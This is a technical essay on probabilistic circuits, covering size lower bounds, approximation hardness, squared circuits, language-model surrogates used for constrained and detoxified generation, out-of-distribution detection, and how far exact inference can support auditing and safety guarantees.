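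With three towns and roads a, b and c, the valid networks are those with exactly two roads. If each product has one factor for a and another for b and c, the circuit needs two products. One combines a with exactly one of b and c, and the other includes b and c but not a. With more towns, the roads chosen in one factor restrict the choices in the other so tightly that each product covers only an exponentially small share of the valid networks, so the circuit needs exponentially many products. The result depends on no unproved assumption, and it also rules out a sequence of small circuits that converges to the distribution.

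### What determinism costs

Lower bounds on the size of logical circuits can also give lower bounds for probabilistic ones. In *A Compilation of Succinctness Results for Arithmetic Circuits*, de Colnet and Mengel (2021) replace each sum in a circuit with "or", each product with "and", and each positive constant with "true". The resulting logical circuit has the same graph and is true in exactly the states where the original is positive. The replacement preserves decomposability, determinism and smoothness. So if a logical function has no small deterministic and decomposable circuit, neither does any distribution that is positive exactly where the function is true.

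De Colnet and Mengel used this translation to compare eight types of circuit with non-negative weights. They found that making a decomposable circuit smooth increases its size at most polynomially, while making it deterministic can increase its size exponentially. Adding smoothness can also increase the size exponentially under the looser rule for product nodes that Poon and Domingos used. They proved all these gaps without relying on unproven complexity assumptions.

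The Sauerhoff function is an example of how requiring determinism can make a circuit larger. It takes a square grid of zeros and ones and is true if the grid passes at least one of two tests. The grid passes the row test if an odd number of its rows each contain a number of ones divisible by three. The column test is the same, but for columns.

A program that reads the grid row by row can apply the row test by remembering only the current row's remainder after division by three and whether the number of qualifying rows so far is odd or even. To apply the column test in the same order, it would have to remember a remainder for every column, which allows 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, combinations for a 20 × 20 grid. A decomposable circuit avoids this by using one sub-circuit that goes through the grid by rows and another by columns. A sum node adds the two, and the total size is proportional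 to the number of cells.

This circuit is not deterministic, because many grids pass both tests. A deterministic circuit must count these grids only once, so it can't treat the two tests separately. In effect, a deterministic and decomposable circuit of size s divides the passing grids into at most s non-overlapping blocks. Each block contains all combinations of certain patterns in one part of the grid with certain patterns in the rest. Martin Sauerhoff proved that the number of these blocks must grow exponentially with the width of the grid.

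### Allowing some error

Allowing a small error does not always make a compact deterministic circuit possible. *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits* (Leland and Choi, 2025) measures error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It turns the small circuit for the Sauerhoff function into a probability distribution and shows that any deterministic and decomposable circuit that approximates this distribution to within a distance of almost 1/16 has exponential size.

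The proof converts a good approximation into a logical circuit. If a deterministic circuit is close to the target distribution, a program can remove its very improbable states without making it much larger. The remaining states form a deterministic logical circuit that agrees with the Sauerhoff function on more than three quarters of all grids. Sauerhoff's bound holds even for circuits that are wrong on nearly a quarter of grids, so this logical circuit must be exponentially large, and so must the approximation.

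Leland and Choi also proved that finding a close approximation is NP-hard for any kind of model with tractable marginals. They take a logical formula f over n variables and add one more variable, Y. They then define a uniform distribution over the states where Y = 1 and f is true, plus the single state where Y = 0 and all other variables are 1. The probability that Y = 1 is 0 if f has no solution, and s/(s + 1), which is at least one half, if f has s ≥ 1 solutions.

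In a model within a total variation distance of 1/4, this probability would be below 1/4 if f has no solution and above 1/4 if it has one. Computing one marginal would therefore decide whether f has a solution, which is NP-hard. The same argument applies to other measures of distance, such as Kullback-Leibler divergence, where a value below 1/8 guarantees a total variation distance below 1/4.

Leland and Choi conclude that, unless P = NP, circuits of polynomial size cannot approximate every distribution, but their proof shows instead that no fast method can always find such a circuit. If the formula f has exactly one solution, the distribution has only two possible states, and a circuit with one sum node and two product nodes represents it exactly. Building that circuit, however, requires solving f. Either result is discouraging for someone who wants to compile a compact model into an approximate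 circuit.

### Easy marginals without any small circuit

The road example has no small decomposable circuit with non-negative weights, but its determinant has a small arithmetic circuit that uses subtraction. In *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization*, Broadrick, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked whether every distribution with tractable marginals has a small circuit of a broader kind, which allows negative weights and product nodes whose children share variables, as long as no variable appears squared in the final polynomial. Such circuits cover nearly all known models with tractable marginals.

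The answer is no, assuming that not all counting problems in #P can be solved in polynomial time, which is a weaker assumption than P ≠ NP. The counterexample is a function built from parity constraints, which require an odd number of ones among certain variables. It has n main variables, and each set of three main variables has its own two extra variables, y and z. One constraint requires an odd number of ones among y and the three main variables, and another requires exactly one of y and z to be 1.

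Marginals of this function are easy to compute because parity constraints are linear equations in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Each independent equation halves the number of solutions. A program fixes the evidence variables, uses Gaussian elimination to count the independent equations that remain, and calculates the number of solutions from that count.

Counting only the solutions with a given number of ones is much harder. Setting a y to 0 forces its three main variables to contain an odd number of ones. Leaving y free removes this restriction, because y can take whichever value satisfies the constraint. Any set of three-variable parity constraints can therefore be imposed by setting the corresponding y variables to 0 and leaving the others free. Exactly one variable in each y–z pair is 1, so the extra variables always contribute the same number of ones. Counting the function's solutions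 with a given number of ones therefore also counts the solutions of the chosen constraints with a given number of ones, which is #P-complete.

The method described earlier for counting alarms has a counterpart for the broader circuits that Broadrick and colleagues consider, so a small circuit for the function would make that count easy. If a program could also construct the circuit quickly, every problem in #P would have a fast solution.

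Circuits also support virtual evidence, which rescales the probabilities of a variable's values without fixing one of them. For example, if an unreliable sensor's reading is four times as likely when a valve is open as when it is closed, an auditor can set the indicators for open and closed to 4 and 1 and then divide by the new total. Broadrick and colleagues proved a partial converse. In a model of computation that handles real numbers exactly, any function with a fast algorithm for virtual evidence also has a small arithmetic circuit. A more compact type of model would therefore probably be unable to answer some of the questions that circuits can.

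### The proof that VP differs from VNP

A recent advance in algebra strengthens this result. The permanent of an n × n matrix is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of the products. The determinant has arithmetic circuits of polynomial size, and Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that the permanent does not. His conjecture is known as VP ≠ VNP.

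Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic proved the conjecture on November 23, 2026, and that OpenAI released another proof later that day. Anthropic's proof shows that circuits for the permanent have size at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c and all large n. This bound grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow notes that nobody yet knows whether all problems in #P can be solved in polynomial time. Broadrick and colleagues' assumption is therefore still unproved. But the new theorem lets us reach their main conclusion without that assumption, using a different example.

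The uniform distribution over n × n grids of zeros and ones with an odd number of ones in every row and every column is defined only by parity constraints, so Gaussian elimination gives every marginal quickly. Each row needs at least one 1, so a grid has at least n ones. A grid with exactly n ones has a single 1 in each row and each column. Sixteen 3 × 3 grids satisfy the constraints, and six of them have exactly three ones. These six correspond to the six products in the permanent of a 3 × 3 matrix.

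Suppose this distribution had a polynomial-size arithmetic circuit. We could replace the indicator for a 1 in each cell with that cell's matrix entry, and set every indicator for a 0 to 1. The part of the output that comes from grids with exactly n ones would then be the permanent, up to a known constant factor. Extracting that part increases the circuit's size only polynomially, so the permanent would have a polynomial-size circuit, which the new theorem rules out. Some distributions with easy marginals therefore have no polynomial-size arithmetic circuit, even if negative weights are allowed.

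The new theorem does not change the other lower bounds. The bounds of Martens and Medabalimi, of de Colnet and Mengel, and of Leland and Choi (for deterministic circuits) were already unconditional. They are exponential because they concern more restricted circuits. The NP-hardness of approximation rules out fast methods only if P ≠ NP, which *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes as the biggest open problem in mathematics.

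### Negative weights

Allowing subtraction can make circuits exponentially smaller, and de Colnet and Mengel note that most operations remain tractable. For example, a smooth and decomposable circuit with subtraction still computes marginals in one pass. But it is difficult to ensure that such a circuit never gives a negative probability. Squared circuits solve this by squaring the circuit's values, which may be negative, and dividing by the total of the squares.

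For example, let component A equal 1 in all four states of a pressure alarm and a temperature alarm, and let component B equal 1 if both alarms sound and 0 otherwise. The circuit A − B equals 0 if both alarms sound and 1 in the other three states. Squaring and rescaling gives each of those three states probability 1/3.

In an ordinary mixture, an auditor can read a weight of 0.3 as "this component produces 30% of cases". Here, summing A² − 2AB + B² over the four states gives a squared total of 4 − 2 + 1 = 3. Dividing by 3 would give A a share of 4/3, B a share of 1/3 and their interaction a share of −2/3, so the components no longer represent groups of cases. The sign of a weight can also mislead. The negative weight on B reduces the probability that both alarms sound to zero in A − B, but raises it to 4/7 in A − 3B, where the squared values are 1, 1, 1 and 4.

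In 2023, Lorenzo Loconte and colleagues studied distributions in which certain pairs of variables are linked. A state's probability is proportional to (1 − k)², where k is the number of linked pairs whose variables are both 1. The circuit to be squared needs only a constant and one term for each link, but for some patterns of links, a structured-decomposable circuit with non-negative weights must have exponential size. Its products must all be zero in every state where k is 1, because those states have probability zero and no negative terms can cancel a positive one.

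In 2024, Loconte, Stefan Mengel and Antonio Vergari proved that some distributions have small circuits with non-negative weights but no small squared circuits. They proposed sum-of-squares circuits, which add several squared circuits together and can be exponentially smaller than either kind. The outer sum is an ordinary mixture, so its weights are shares of cases, but the sums inside each square are not ordinary mixtures.

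Squaring also adds computation, because computing marginals generally requires multiplying the circuit by itself. This multiplication requires structured decomposability and can square the number of edges. De Colnet and Mengel proved that negative weights do not make deterministic circuits smaller. Only one complete subcircuit contributes to each state, so no terms cancel, and replacing every constant with its absolute value gives the same distribution.

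### Why language is difficult for circuits

*The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* traces the gap between circuits and language models to how circuits turn hidden states into predictions and how they pass information between distant words.

A hidden Markov model predicts the next word by averaging the word distributions of its hidden states. With 128 states, it can give at most 128 different words a probability above one half across all contexts, however large its vocabulary. If the average gives a word more than one half, at least one state must do so too, and each state can do this for only one word. A Transformer computes an unrestricted score, or logit, for every word and converts the scores into probabilities. Even with few internal dimensions, it can make almost any word nearly certain.

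To measure how much this matters, Zhao and colleagues built a Logit-HMM, which computes logits from the logarithms of the hidden-state probabilities, and a Prob-Transformer, which has to average fixed word distributions as a circuit does. They compared both with an ordinary hidden Markov model and a two-layer Transformer.

| Test | Training data | Possible outputs | Hidden dimensions | Result by validation loss |
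|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last letter of a word | English words and roots | 54 characters | 4 to 10 | Both logit models beat their probability-based versions |
| Penn Treebank | About 20,000 sequences of 64 tokens | 50,257 tokens | 8 to 128 | Logit-HMM about equal to the Transformer |
| WikiText-103 subset | 200,000 sequences of 128 tokens | 50,257 tokens | 8 to 128 | Logit-HMM beats the ordinary HMM and the Prob-Transformer but not the Transformer |

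The Penn Treebank result suggests that much of the gap on small datasets comes from the output step. But these Transformers had only two layers and at most 128 hidden dimensions, so the result doesn't show that a Logit-HMM could match a modern language model.

The change also gives up the main advantage of a circuit, which is that an auditor can ask for any marginal and get an exact answer. A Logit-HMM can still compute the probability of the next word given all the previous ones. But if an earlier word is missing, it has to calculate and rescale a separate set of logits for each word that could fill the gap, because the program can no longer use the distributive law to move the sum inside the calculation. Five missing words would give about 3 × 10^23 combinations.

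On WikiText-103, the remaining gap probably comes in part from how the models handle context. In a Transformer, the attention mechanism varies which earlier words influence the next one depending on the text, while a structured-decomposable circuit combines variables according to the same vtree for every text. In a hidden Markov model, all information from the beginning of a text about the rest has to pass through the current hidden state. Even in the model with 524,288 states described in the previous section, that state can carry at most 19 bits. Identifying one of the model's 8,192 word pieces takes 13 bits and identifying two takes 26, so the state can't reliably store an arbitrary pair.

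Zhao and colleagues measure this capacity by separation rank, the smallest number of products that sum to a given function of two groups of variables, where each product has one factor per group. For example, two control rooms might have 20 alarms each, with every alarm in one room copying its partner in the other and all 2^20 patterns equally likely. If the vtree first separates the rooms, the circuit needs about a million products, one for each pattern, but 20 small factors are enough if the vtree keeps each alarm with its partner.

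Structured-decomposable circuits can match the separation rank of a Transformer on splits that follow the vtree, but they do much worse when different examples in the data need different splits. Zhao and colleagues also prove that decomposable circuits without a fixed vtree can represent more, but nobody yet has a good way to train them.

### Size and readability

Each structural constraint makes some questions easier to answer but can make the circuit larger. A fixed vtree also helps readers because they only have to learn one way of splitting the variables. But if that split doesn't suit the data, the circuit needs many more hidden states to carry information across it.

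The same tension affects tree-shaped circuits, in which each node has only one parent. LearnSPN builds these, so an auditor can trace each node to a single set of records. Martens and Medabalimi proved that some distributions have compact circuits with shared nodes but no compact tree-shaped ones. For the rule that an even number of valves is open, the increase in size is modest. With 32 valves, a circuit that repeatedly splits them in half needs 64 input nodes with sharing and 1,024 without.

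These lower bounds apply to specially chosen families of distributions and describe how circuit size grows with the number of variables. They don't show that a circuit for a particular hospital's records must be large. To find out whether it must be, an auditor has to train circuits of different types and compare their size and accuracy.

If a distribution has a large gap, the smaller circuit may also be easier to understand. The small circuit for the Sauerhoff function has one part that tests rows and one that tests columns, and a person can describe each in a sentence. A deterministic circuit would let a program find the most probable grid in one pass, but for a large grid it would be too big for anyone to read.

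## What is an exact answer worth when the model is wrong?

When a distribution has no compact circuit, or nobody can find one, the developer has to use a circuit that fits imperfectly. That circuit still gives exact answers, but they describe its own distribution, not the one that produced the data.

Suppose a circuit trained on a plant's shutdown records gives a relief valve a 0.2% probability of sticking. This figure could be wrong for three reasons. The program could have miscalculated it, although a circuit rules this out apart from rounding. The circuit could have learned the wrong distribution, because its structure was unsuitable, the records were too few or the training went badly. Or the plant could have changed since training, for example because the operator replaced the valves. Exact inference doesn't fix a bad fit or a changed plant, but it helps an auditor find them because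 the calculation is already ruled out as a cause.

### What more data cannot fix

Training by maximum likelihood looks for the weights that make the training records most probable. Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, show what this achieves when the records come from a language model, and the same equation holds for any source of data. If P is the distribution that produces the records and Q is the model, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is

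KL(P‖Q) = average of log P(x) − average of log Q(x),

where both averages are over records drawn from P. The first average doesn't depend on the model, so raising the second lowers the divergence by the same amount. With unlimited data and perfect training, the result is the member of the model family with the smallest divergence from the truth. It equals the truth only if the family contains it.

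The two can be far apart. For example, let X1 and X2 be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let X3 be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Only four states can occur, 000, 011, 101 and 110, each with probability 1/4.

Suppose the developer uses tree-shaped models, in which each variable depends directly on at most one other. The program measures the dependence between each pair of variables and finds none, because all four combinations of any two variables are equally likely. The best tree-shaped model therefore treats all three variables as independent and gives each of the eight possible states probability 1/8, which makes every pairwise marginal correct.

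The true probability that X3 = 1 given X1 = X2 = 1 is 0, but the model gives 0.125 / 0.25 = 0.5. That is the exact answer for this model, and more records would not change it. The model's divergence from the true distribution is 1 bit, because every state that occurs has twice the probability that the model gives it.

A slightly richer circuit represents the distribution perfectly:

0.5x1(0.5x2x̄3 + 0.5x̄2x3) + 0.5x̄1(0.5x2x3 + 0.5x̄2x̄3)

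But a learning program has to look at all three variables together to find it. LearnSPN would also choose the independent model if it tested the columns only in pairs.

The divergence also becomes infinite if the model gives probability zero to a state that occurs, but it increases only slightly if the model gives some probability to impossible states. A model that gives 1% of its probability to impossible states and is otherwise perfect has a divergence of only 0.0145 bits. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the circuit has learned which states are impossible.

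### Rare events in a model that fits well

Suppose the valve sticks in 0.1% of shutdowns, and the pressure alarm always sounds when it does. A circuit matches the plant's distribution except that its alarm never sounds when the valve sticks. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.001, so the circuit's probability for any event is off by at most 0.1 percentage points. But its probability of an alarm given a stuck valve is 0 when it should be 1.

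Leland and Choi proved that a small total variation distance guarantees that some answers are accurate, but not others. If the distance is below ε, every marginal is within ε of its true value, and so is the probability of the most probable state. But the error in a conditional probability can be as large as the distance divided by the probability of the evidence. At a distance of 0.001, the error is at most 0.002 for evidence that occurs half the time and 0.1 for evidence that occurs 1% of the time. For evidence that occurs 0.1% of the time, the bound is 1, so the answer could be anything.

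Relative error is a stricter test than total variation distance. Leland and Choi showed that if a model gets every marginal right to within a factor of 1 + ε, its total variation distance is at most ε/2, but a small distance does not guarantee small relative errors. To prove this, they take an event with a very small probability, divide the probabilities of all its states by a number K, and scale up the other states to compensate. If the event has probability one in a million and K is 1,000, the altered model gives it a probability of one in a billion, yet the total variation distance between the two distributions is less than one in a million.

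Such mistakes also barely change likelihood scores. If the alarm sounds in 99% of the shutdowns with a stuck valve but the circuit's figure is 1%, the error adds 0.0065 bits per record to the divergence. The LearnSPN and RAT-SPN scores on the NLTCS survey differed by more than ten times as much, and even that difference may not have been meaningful.

A circuit can compute a one-in-a-million probability as quickly as any other, but a training set of 10,000 records has only about a 1% chance of containing such an event. The circuit's estimate therefore comes mainly from the independence assumptions in its product nodes. Suppose a valve sticks in one shutdown in 1,000, an alarm fails in one in 1,000, and a product node treats the two failures as independent. The circuit multiplies the two probabilities and gets one in a million for both failures happening together. If a power cut causes both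 failures in one shutdown in 10,000, the true probability is at least a hundred times higher.

### Unfamiliar inputs

After the plant changes, the circuit may receive inputs unlike anything in its training data, called out-of-distribution inputs. Rejecting inputs with low probability may not be enough to catch these, even though the circuit computes each input's probability exactly.

This often fails when there are many variables. Suppose 100 sensors each read "high" 60% of the time, independently. An ordinary record has about 60 high readings, because there are so many different records like that. The record with 100 high readings will practically never occur, but it is about 11 million times as probable as any single record with 60. A rule that rejected improbable records would accept the all-high record and reject ordinary ones. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution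 Detection* (Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan, 2026) notes that deep generative models can also give unfamiliar data a higher likelihood than familiar data.

Classifiers have a related problem. In *Probabilistic Circuits That Know What They Don't Know*, Ventola, Braun and colleagues (2023) trained a RAT-SPN to recognise digits in SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They then tested whether the entropy of its predictions could be used to flag pictures of other objects and scenes as unfamiliar. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the house numbers, the circuit flagged only 24% of the images from LSUN, a set of scene photographs.

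The likely cause is that a classifier only compares the digits with each other. If a picture of a bedroom has probability 10^−900 under the model for "3" and at most 10^−905 under each of the other nine, the circuit assigns a probability above 99.99% to "3".

Ventola and colleagues adapted a remedy from neural networks called dropout. A program removes connections at random, runs the network many times and treats the variation in the results as a measure of uncertainty. In a circuit, a single upward pass can compute the mean and variance of each node's value without any random runs. If each edge below a sum node stays with probability q, and the children's values v are fixed, the formulas are

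mean = q Σ wv, variance = q(1 − q) Σ w²v².

For an approved applicant from district A, the three children of the loan circuit's root contribute 0.09, 0.024 and 0.054. With q = 0.9 and dropout only at the root, the standard deviation is 21% of the mean. It would be 33% if a single child contributed everything. The method therefore gives a higher uncertainty when a value depends on only a few parts of the circuit.

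The table shows how well each model flagged unfamiliar images, averaged over all thresholds (higher is better).

| Model trained on house numbers | CIFAR-100 | CINIC | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 29.3 | 29.9 | 30.3 |
| Circuit with one-pass dropout | 64.6 | 66.1 | 81.8 |
| Circuit with 100 random runs | 68.5 | 70.0 | 84.9 |
| Simple neural network | 56.0 | 58.1 | 55.9 |
| Simple neural network with 100 random runs | 80.8 | 95.9 | 80.5 |

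The ordinary circuit did worse than the simple neural network, so exact inference gave it no advantage here. With one-pass dropout and a mid-range threshold, the circuit rejected 13.2% of the house numbers and missed 10.2% of the LSUN images. At its best threshold, the ordinary circuit rejected 28.7% and missed 21.8%. With one-pass dropout, however, somebody has to choose the dropout rate, and the uncertainty for a classification is approximate.

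Bhumika K and colleagues look at batches of records instead of single ones. Their program computes the values of many nodes, not only the root, for each record and averages them over the batch. It then compares these averages with those expected under the circuit's own distribution, which it can compute exactly if the circuit is structured-decomposable. A large difference suggests that the batch comes from another distribution.

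They trained circuits on one class of a dataset and used the other classes as unfamiliar data. On five datasets of tabular records, the test detected 71.6% of unfamiliar batches of 10 and 98.7% of batches of 100. A test that used only the root's likelihood detected 27.6% and 54.2%. For single records, the new test's detection rate was 4.0%, slightly below its intended false-alarm rate of 5%. A plant operator could therefore use it to detect that shutdowns in general have changed, but not that last night's shutdown was unusual.

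The false alarms are informative too. On batches of 1,000 drawn from the circuit itself, the test raised an alarm about 6% of the time. With real, familiar records held out of training, the rate was 17.8%, and with full-size MNIST digits it was 82.3%. These alarms would be a nuisance to someone watching for unfamiliar inputs, but for an auditor they are correct, because they show that the circuit's distribution differs from the data it was supposed to learn.

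The test can also show where the difference lies. For a circuit trained on zeros and tested on eights, the nodes with the largest differences covered the centre of the image, where an eight has strokes and a zero does not. But computing the exact threshold can take time proportional to the cube of the circuit's size for each pair of nodes. For a circuit with a million nodes, that is up to 10^18 steps per pair.

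### Circuits that stand in for language models

When a model can't answer a question directly, developers sometimes train a circuit to imitate it, using samples from the model as training data. The circuit, called a surrogate, gives answers that are exact for its own distribution but only approximate for the original model.

The best-developed surrogates are hidden Markov models that imitate language models. Suppose a language model must write a sentence containing the word "snow". At each step it gives a probability for every possible next word, but it can't efficiently compute how likely "snow" is to appear later. A hidden Markov model can. GeLaTo, the system that Zhang and colleagues built in 2023, combines the two:

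P(next word | constraint) ∝ P_language model(next word) × P_surrogate(constraint met later | text so far, next word)

If the language model gives "cold" a probability of 0.3 and "desert" 0.1, and the surrogate gives "snow" a probability of 0.2 after "cold" and 0.01 after "desert", the products are 0.06 and 0.001. The preference for "cold" over "desert" rises from 3:1 to 60:1.

*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) extended this to any rule that a simple machine can check word by word, such as a list of required phrases or a limit on length. The paper's system, Ctrl-G, met the constraints in 100% of its tests. GPT-4 met them in 57% of tests when continuing a story and 36% when inserting a passage.

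This success rate only requires the surrogate to give probability zero to words that make the constraint impossible to meet, which is a matter of logic and doesn't depend on how well the surrogate imitates the language model. The quality of the text does depend on the imitation. In the GeLaTo experiments, which used a surrogate with 4,096 hidden states for GPT-2 Large, the text improved as the surrogate's fit improved. Ctrl-G used 32,768 hidden states and about 2 billion parameters to imitate a language model with 7 billion. The evidence that this imitation was close enough is mostly indirect. Human raters gave Ctrl-G's story continuations 4.08 out of 5, against 4.40 for GPT-4, and its insertions 3.67, against 3.44 for GPT-4.

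In *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more directly how well a surrogate imitates GPT-2 Large. They gave the surrogate the words "they fired the coach after just one" and then replaced "coach" with "employee". A reader would expect "season" or "game" to become less likely, but the surrogate's predictions hardly changed. A surrogate with 4,096 hidden states can carry forward at most 12 bits of information about the earlier text.

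Their solution uses the language model to choose the probabilities of the hidden states, while the hidden Markov model still computes everything about the future. This lowered perplexity by 10–15% overall and by 60% for the next word piece, which shows how poor the ordinary surrogate was. A 10% reduction means that the ordinary surrogate gave each actual word piece, on average, about 0.9 times the probability that the new surrogate gave it. Over 20 word pieces, that ratio falls to 0.9^20, or about one eighth. GPT-2's own probabilities for its text are, on average, higher than even the new surrogate's.

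Steering can work well despite this. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) used a hidden Markov model as a surrogate to make text less toxic. The paper states that the calculation is exact only relative to that model and that the approximation lies in the earlier training. The method also had to score toxicity by multiplying one weight per word piece, which ignores word order. Still, Yidou-Weng and colleagues report that TRACE lowered GPT-2's average worst-case toxicity score from 0.385 to 0.163. Their own better surrogate lowered it only slightly further, to 0.152.

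A surrogate used to steer a language model only has to give higher probabilities to roughly the right words, and the language model's own probabilities correct it at every step. But an auditor who wants to know how often the language model will produce a forbidden phrase needs an accurate number. If the surrogate's answer is one in 100,000, the calculation puts no bound on how far that is from the true rate.

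A safer approach is to use the surrogate to find texts that contain the phrase, then compute the exact probability of each complete text under the language model. The sum of these probabilities over distinct texts is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that the phrase appears. This method gives no matching upper bound, because the surrogate may have missed the most likely texts.

Newer systems use the same kind of surrogate for other purposes. *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (2025) uses one to enforce an output format while the language model solves the task, and *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) uses one to steer a model's reasoning.

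### Safety guarantees and world models

The same limitation affects proposals to prove that AI systems are safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states what must not happen, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification. The resulting guarantee holds "with respect to the world model".

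A circuit could serve as the world model for a plant controller. Suppose the specification limits the probability of an accident to 0.1% and the circuit gives exactly 0.05%. The controller passes, but the guarantee holds for the real plant only if the circuit's figure is within 0.05 percentage points of the true probability, which nobody has proved.

One reply is that the world model needn't be complete or precise, as long as it errs on the side of caution. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a set of world models instead of one and recommend overestimating the possible effects where feasible. Suppose an accident follows 5% of shutdowns in which the valve sticks and 0.01% of other shutdowns. If the valve sticks 0.1% of the time, the accident probability is about 0.015%. A cautious verifier could allow for the valve sticking up to 1% of the time, and the worst case would be about 0.06%, still within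 the limit. But if it had to allow for up to 5%, the worst case would be about 0.26% and the proof would fail. Widening this range also covers only errors in how often the valve sticks, not a power cut that disables the valve and the alarm together, unless somebody has thought to include one in the model.

Another reply is to measure the world model's error and include it in the guarantee. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for world models that agents learn from experience and that people can analyse formally, and it cites work on learning such models with a measurable error. But errors add up over time. If each step of a forecast is within a total variation distance of 0.001 from the truth, a 100-step forecast can be off by almost 0.1.

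The controller can also make the model's rare errors common by acting differently from the plant's operators. Suppose the operators opened a certain bypass valve in only 0.1% of the recorded situations, and the new controller opens it every day. The world model could be within 0.001 of the records and still be completely wrong about what happens when the bypass is open. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish a world model's safety. Errors can also enter through the observations, the system's memory, the way it carries out actions and the feedback it learns from.

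### What an auditor can check

Nobody has a formula for the true distribution, so an auditor can't measure how far a circuit is from it. The auditor can instead compare the circuit with records that the developer didn't use in training. The exclusive-or example shows how much the choice of comparison matters.

| Check on the independent model | What the model predicts | What the records show | Exposes the error? |
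|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of new records | −3 bits | −3 bits | No |
| Calibration of X3 | 1 in 50% of cases | 1 in 50% of cases | No |
| Any pair of variables | 25% for each combination | 25% for each combination | No |
| Average values of the circuit's nodes | The same for every record | The same for every record | No |
| Share of records with an even number of ones | 50% | 100% | Yes |

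Held-out likelihood, the probability that a circuit gives to new records, is good for comparing models. The independent model scores −3 bits and the richer exclusive-or circuit scores −2 bits on the same records, which shows that the independent model is missing something. The −3 bits alone would not reveal this, because data drawn from the independent model would get the same score on average.

Calibration means that events the circuit gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. A model can be calibrated overall but badly wrong for particular groups. The independent model always gives X3 = 1 a probability of 50%, and X3 is 1 half the time. The error appears only when the auditor looks separately at the records where X1 and X2 are both 1.

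The last row of the table is a posterior predictive test. The auditor chooses a feature of the data, works out what the model implies about it, and compares this with real records. (Strictly, such a test also averages over all weights that are plausible given the data, while an auditor with one trained circuit uses only its weights.) Most models require simulated datasets for this, but a circuit can compute the implications for many features exactly. For example, the method for counting alarms gives the full distribution of the number of ones. The chance that 20 records from the independent model would all have an even number of ones is about one in a million, so 20 real records are enough to reject it.

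The auditor still has to choose a feature that reveals the error, and there are few records of rare cases to compare. Among 10,000 new shutdown records, about ten will include a stuck valve. If the alarm sounded in all ten and the circuit computed a 1% chance of an alarm each time, the circuit is clearly wrong. But if the alarm sounded in seven and the circuit computed a 50% chance, the difference could easily be due to chance, since a fair coin gives seven or more heads in ten tosses about 17% of the time.

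The records must also be recent. Records from before the operator replaced the valves can show only that the circuit fitted the plant with the old valves.

When a combination of failures has never occurred, the auditor cannot use records to confirm the probability the circuit gives it. The auditor can only examine the assumptions behind that probability, such as the product node's assumption that the valve and the alarm are independent. To see that this assumption is wrong, the auditor has to know that the two share a power supply.

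## Do the hidden variables behind sum nodes mean anything?

A circuit can represent a shared power supply with one sum node. Suppose one child describes shutdowns with a power cut and the other describes all other shutdowns. The valve and the alarm can then be independent within each child and still tend to fail together across all shutdowns. The records don't need a column for power cuts, because a learning program might find this split from the failures alone. An auditor who found the node could learn of a common cause that nobody had recorded. But a sum node in a learned circuit may divide the records in a way that doesn't correspond to anything in the plant.

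### A sum node as an unobserved variable

Poon and Domingos treat each sum node as a hidden variable with one state for each child. The circuit sums over these states just as it sums over an observed variable that a question leaves unspecified. In the loan circuit, the hidden variable is which of the three groups an applicant belongs to.

Lower in a circuit, the weights are conditional probabilities. Suppose a circuit for the plant first chooses between a planned shutdown, with weight 0.4, and a fault, with weight 0.6. In the fault branch, a second sum node chooses between a pressure fault and a cooling fault, with weight 0.5 each. These weights apply only to faults, so 30% of all shutdowns are pressure faults. A few such choices can describe many groups. If a product node has 30 children and each is a sum node with two children, they describe 2^30 groups, or more than a billion.

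When a program generates a random example from a circuit, each child it picks corresponds to a state of a hidden variable. The hidden variables also justify EM training, a standard method for models with unobserved variables. For each record, EM needs the probability that the record came through a given sum node and its child k:

P(node reached and child k chosen | record) = D × w_k × C_k / S

Here S is the value at the root, D is the derivative of S with respect to the sum node, w_k is the child's weight and C_k is the child's value. Poon and Domingos left out C_k, and Peharz and colleagues pointed out that training would then never change the weights. At the root of the loan circuit, the formula without C_k gives shares of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 for every applicant. With C_k, the shares depend on the applicant, as in the earlier training example.

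### What type of fault is a planned shutdown?

Poon and Domingos justified the hidden variables by adding indicators for their states to the circuit. Peharz and colleagues found that this can break smoothness. For example, suppose we add indicators z_p and z_c to the plant circuit for a pressure fault and a cooling fault. The fault branch then depends on the type of fault, but the branch for planned shutdowns does not.

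To get the probability of a pressure fault, the user sets z_p to 1 and z_c to 0. The planned branch still contributes 0.4, because the circuit specifies the type of fault only when there is a fault. The fault branch contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, for a total of 0.7. The same calculation gives 0.7 for a cooling fault, so the two results add up to 1.4.

Peharz and colleagues fix this with "augmentation", which adds a "twin" sum node to every branch that lacks the hidden variable. Here the circuit multiplies the planned branch by the twin 0.5z_p + 0.5z_c. Each type of fault now has probability 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.5. When both indicators are 1, the twin equals 1, so the probabilities of the alarms stay the same.

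The twin's weights are arbitrary as long as they total one. Equal weights are a natural choice, but weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would raise the overall probability of a pressure fault from 0.5 to 0.66. Half of all faults are pressure faults whatever the twin's weights, so an auditor should read a sum node's weights only as conditional probabilities.

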